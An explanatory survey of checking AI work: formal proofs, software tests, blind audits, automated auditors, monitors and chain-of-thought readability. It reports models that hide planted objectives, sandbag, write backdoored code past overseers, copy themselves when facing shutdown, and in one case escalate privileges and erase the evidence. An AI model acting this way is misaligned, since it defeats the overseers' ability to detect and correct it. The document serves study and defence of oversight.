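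In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether some setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* attempts. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's paper gives a method that takes about

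2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

steps. The O hides a constant multiplier. Since log log *n* grows more slowly than √log *n*, the exponent eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is.

Both companies published Lean proofs, which Lean's kernel could check even though the printed papers were hard to follow and the original version of OpenAI's was reportedly unreadable. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook 2026) described another simplification a month later. The simpler proofs give people a way to understand why the hypothesis is false, which a very long formal proof may not.

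The guarantee still depends on the kernel, which is also a program and can have flaws. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a second flaw. The developers fixed that flaw an hour after receiving a report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

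An independent checker called nanoda did not have the second flaw. But according to Lean's release notes, Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both that flaw and a separate one in nanoda. Independent checkers therefore protect very well against accidents, but less well against an author who can look for flaws in each of them. Even so, examining and repairing a small kernel is far easier than finding out what a large language model might get wrong.

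### Whether the right theorem was proved

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches the claim they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a statement but will reject every attempted proof of it. A statement that is true but different from the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it.

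Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote such a statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the even number, Karazoupis required their sum minus the even number to equal zero. When Lean subtracts whole numbers, it rounds any negative result up to zero. The pair 3 and 3 therefore counts as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20, because 6 minus 20 is rounded up to zero. Six kernel checks accepted the proof, even though 3 and 3 add up to only one of the 999,998 even numbers tested.

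The gap can also arise without trickery. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. For one paper, on an algebra problem open since 1960, the code proves a significant corollary but not the main theorem.

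OpenAI's formal proof about 3-SAT has a smaller gap. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), it establishes a slower running time than the paper does, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. Both results refute the hypothesis, which is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, but they differ greatly at finite *n*. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the paper's method would beat trying every setting once *n* passed 65,536, while the formally proved bound would do so only once *n* passed 2^65,536.

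Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem, but AI models wrote it, and other copies of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed paper. Lean's kernel checks the proof itself, so a mistake shared by the copies would not get an invalid proof accepted. The copies could still all misread a definition in the same way when comparing the formal statement with the paper, and the kernel would not catch that. Anthropic kept the file containing the statement short so that a person could check it.

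Both formal proofs also count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers describe an ordinary computer. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains that authors leave such details informal because facts about running time that are too obvious to mention on paper can be very complicated to prove in Lean. An outside volunteer, Carlos Toledo, later reported checks that connect the two kinds of machine, though parts of the connecting argument are still in prose.

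Longer definitions make this harder. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To be sure of the theorem's statement, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. A proof can be millions of lines long without adding to this reading, because a person has to read only the definitions and the statement.

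Physicists faced the same question with quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's AI proved that the theory exists in four dimensions, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) compared the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal one. OpenAI's first test theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's proof passed.

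In their later statement, Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A proof checker cannot detect this, because the validity of a step does not depend on who discovered it. The committee's decision to hold back the material while it checked these points was controversial. It now favours a short, fixed delay for such results, so that each comes out with an account of what it establishes.

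### How software tests differ from proof

Programmers usually check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expect. Tests take little effort and catch many mistakes, but they cover only the cases that someone wrote. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying a billion of them every second would take almost 600 years. If a fault affects one input in a million, a run of 10,000 random tests will miss it 99% of the time.

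Code can also pass tests without doing the job. A program that stored the expected answers to ten test cases would pass all ten and fail on everything else. To win the Backdoor Code game, a model had to write a program that passed its original tests, gave a wrong answer on an input the model had chosen, and did not look suspicious to the overseer. One of GPT-4o's backdoors got past all but three of the overseers. Training a model to pass tests can therefore reward it for exploiting gaps in them.

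A formal proof can rule out any hidden input that triggers a wrong result, as long as the formal specification describes the right result. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

Specifications can have gaps too. If the specification for a compression program required only that decompressing a compressed file give back the original, a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. A good specification would also require smaller files, but no program can shrink every possible file, so its author would have to decide which files should shrink and by how much.

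Much of what people ask of AI systems has no complete specification. For example, if a system is asked whether a ship is carrying weapons parts, a proof could show only that its answer follows from the intelligence reports, not that the reports are true.

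## Audits and monitoring of AI systems

Proofs, software tests and human reviewers mostly check one piece of work at a time, but some faults show only across many of a system's answers and actions. For example, a model may slightly favour one country's interests without ever giving an answer that a reviewer would reject. Audits and monitors can look for such faults.

### Blind audits

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know about it to investigate. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting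 some of these flaws and trained it not to admit doing so. The model learned to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly, and it also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams investigated it without knowing how it had been trained. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity down into recognisable features. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, but an outside auditor who can only chat with a model has the same limited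 access as the team that failed.

An earlier auditing game included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added some. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test, which could hide a dangerous skill. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

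The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and flagged all three harmless models. Clearing every model would have been correct for three of the five. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two correctly.

These rates are weak evidence about audits in general, because one team had built the decoys to fool the other. Sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training the sandbaggers on a single correct answer from a test restored their full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that had developed sandbagging on its own might be harder to fix.

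### Automated auditors

Human audits are slow, and a team can't repeat one once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a test for automated auditors. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to disclose them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

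The agent always had ordinary chat access, and in most runs it had one additional tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes varied openings that the target's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
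| Summaries from Petri, an existing automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A change to internal activity that should make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best auditing tools work partly because a model that has learned to hide something in a chat may be more likely to reveal it in other settings. For instance, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up on that clue.

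When the agent had to think of its own prompts for these three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It often didn't use them, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled the agent. Petri's summaries often included ideas such as self-preservation, which the agent then pursued instead of exploring for itself, and models adjusted to be more honest often confessed to faults they did not have.

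Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the fault from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group better resembles a model whose fault arose by accident.

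AuditBench has no harmless models. If the agent's ten guesses are all different, even a successful list contains about nine that do not name the planted fault, and a developer who didn't know the answer would have to investigate them all. The success rates therefore measure how often the agent produces a good lead, not how often it diagnoses the fault.

Newer tools may give auditors better leads. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons, the smallest computing units in a network, before and after a model's final training. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had added. It requires a copy of the model from before that training, which a developer has but an outsider may not.

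### Situations that audits leave out

Developers already use automated auditors on new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits with Petri in 16 scenarios covering four behaviours that could contribute to a loss of human control. Another model runs each audit, and a grader scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as a clear violation.

A score of zero violations can be misleading. In one scenario, models facing shutdown had an opportunity to copy themselves elsewhere. Several passed because they had not noticed that the shutdown would cut their work short, so they never considered copying themselves. A more capable successor with the same dispositions might notice this and fail.

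Repeating a scenario reveals little about how a model would behave in a different one. Suppose an auditor draws 16 scenarios at random from all those a model will meet in use, and the model behaves well in every one. If it would misbehave in a share *q* of all scenarios, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)¹⁶. That is still 5% when *q* is 17%, so the auditor can't confidently rule out misbehavior in one scenario out of six. Running each scenario 20 times would improve the estimate for those 16 but add nothing about the rest. The calculation also assumes that scenarios are drawn at random, whereas real auditors write the ones they can think of.

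Audits are therefore best at finding faults that appear often or in situations somebody expected. In AuditBench, chat alone reliably exposed flattery and self-promotion, which appear in many ordinary answers. Behaviour that appears only in an unusual combination of circumstances, as in the simulation incidents, is much harder to find. Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem, because auditors can't easily make a model sure that nobody is testing it.

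### When monitors block and when they report

A monitor reads what an AI system does, so nobody has to imagine the situation in advance. It may read the commands an agent is about to run, its network traffic or its chain of thought. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the monitors the company introduced or expanded after the simulation incidents.

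| Where the model is working | What happens when it breaks the rules |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own evaluations | A monitor blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Riskier training environments | A similar monitor watches for such attempts, with changes so that training does not encourage the model to evade it |
| Most other internal work by agents | A monitor reviews the records afterwards |
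| Hacking tests run by outside partners | Anthropic asks partners to have a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise |

A monitor that blocks actions has to work without knowing their consequences, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Reporting afterward allows the monitor to use the whole record, but the harm may already have happened. If a mistaken interruption costs *C* and a harmful action costs *H*, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above *C*/(*C* + *H*). That threshold is about 0.05% if an interruption costs $50 and a harmful action costs $100,000. If someone could undo the damage for $200, the threshold would be 20%, and reporting would usually be enough.

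Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some risky evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling tends to catch common faults but miss rare ones. For example, a random review of one transcript in ten would have a 73% chance of missing all three incidents if each occurred in a different transcript.

Human reviewers can also wrongly overrule automated monitors. Anthropic uses such monitors to find flawed training environments, such as tasks that a model can solve only by cheating. In some cases reviewers dismissed a correct flag as a false alarm, so the model kept training on the flawed environment. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

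Monitors can fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. Planting violations to test monitors, as researchers plant errors to test human reviewers, could expose such gaps sooner.

Another change by Anthropic makes safety depend less on what a model believes. The company now asks testing partners to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies whatever the model discovers, whereas a claim stops protecting anyone once it turns out to be false, and the model may then reason that nothing it sees can be real. Partners should also confirm that an exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible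 task is more likely to look outside the permitted systems.

### How long written reasoning will stay useful

Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, but the text may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a leaked answer or the user's own opinion. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, the model relied on the hint. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that models often rely on hints without mentioning them.

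A chain of thought can also record all of a model's reasoning and still be wrong. If a model mistakenly believes that it is attacking a simulation, its reasoning will show no bad intent, and a monitor may accept it, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with Mythos 5.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. One is that the model produces a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning. A model that can solve a hard problem only by writing out its reasoning has to leave evidence, which a model that can solve the problem internally could omit. The paper proposes an indicator for each condition so that developers can report when a condition begins to fail.

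That condition is already weakening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater capability can therefore directly make oversight harder, even if the models aren't trying to hide anything.

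Developers' own choices could speed up the loss of readable reasoning. Some researchers are building models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and it is unclear how much of that reasoning a monitor could recover. Even in ordinary training, if a developer rewards or punishes what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else. Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding or punishing the chain of thought, but found that several configuration errors had caused this in a fraction of its training runs. It has since added technical safeguards.

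None of this shows when written reasoning will become useless. Tasks that take hours still produce a lot of text and many visible actions. The loss will probably be gradual and affect short pieces of reasoning first. These include a suspicion that a situation is a test or a decision to ignore a warning, which are among the things investigators most want to see.

### Turning internal activity into text

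Researchers have looked for ways to read information inside a model that does not appear in its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation, the list of numbers inside the model at a particular point in a text, and describes it in words. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the recovered numbers closely match the originals, on the theory that if the numbers can be recovered from a description, it must contain much of their information.

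Anthropic has used these tools in several audits. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it used them to find cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported this reading. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two later cases. During training, Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. An early version of Mythos Preview used a security flaw to give itself extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The tool's output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

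However, the descriptions contain a lot of invented detail. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four of the tools that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each description into claims and compared these with the text the model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted that text or had no support in it. In one example they quote, a tool of this type called a singer Kristopher Ellis and then Tracy Ellzell, although the text gave his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell.

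The same descriptions were still informative. Using only a description, another model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates about 97 to 99% of the time. In the example, the tool got the names wrong but correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name.

These error rates may overstate how often the tool makes things up, because an accurate report of an unspoken thought would also have no support in the text. If a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that, a correct report of the suspicion counts as an error. Even so, the most valuable claims are those that go beyond the text, and an auditor can't tell from the text which of them the tool made up.

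Part of the problem is what training rewards. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can identify an activation while describing its role wrongly, much as a nickname can pick out the right person without being true of them. Lek and colleagues show that accurate information can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the training error is the squared distance between the true direction and the guess, each an arrow of length 1. Without a description, any guess has an expected error of 2. The accurate description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two average to zero, so the best guess still has an expected error of 2 and the tool gets no credit for the description.

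Lek and colleagues changed the reward to count partial information of this kind, which slowed the growth of invented claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing instead had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims much more accurate, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague.

Neither change shows why a model acted as it did. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the tool could detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and their improvements did not help. In related work they cite, several tools for reading internal activity, including this one, predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than reading the transcript did. That limits the tools' use in incidents like Anthropic's, where a central question was whether the model would have stopped if it had read the evidence fairly.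 Running the tools on every word of a long transcript also takes too much computation, although Bazzani and Mossing had some success averaging the activity over a longer stretch of text.

Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey wrote in an update of December 3, 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can point an investigator to a passage worth examining, and the investigator can then check what they suggest with a second method.

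### Outside review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer has to judge from all this evidence whether a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. The case rests on eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong ability to act covertly and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone undetected.

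Anthropic supports the second of these claims with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could make several of them misleading at once, and Anthropic lists evaluation awareness, which was unexpectedly common, among the report's limitations.

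METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

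A finding that a system is safe because it can't do much harm unnoticed goes out of date as models improve, so the developer has to establish it again for each new model. Mythos 5.2, which came out after the period METR reviewed, is better at the kind of unwritten reasoning that would help a model act covertly. It may still be safe, but the July assessment doesn't show that it is.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the criticism by early December 2026. It had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback before publication led to minor wording changes and clarifications but did not change the conclusions.

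METR's broader access, in place since October 15, covers six of its staff, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Better access lets reviewers see what they need, but it only partly solves the problem of sharing their evidence with others. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered the speed of research rather than misalignment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but outsiders had to trust its reading of that material.

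Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic obstacle in the lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor of a company's accounts, by contrast, can apply agreed standards. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra argues that standards can't develop while the evidence stays private, because other researchers need to see it to work out which methods to trust.
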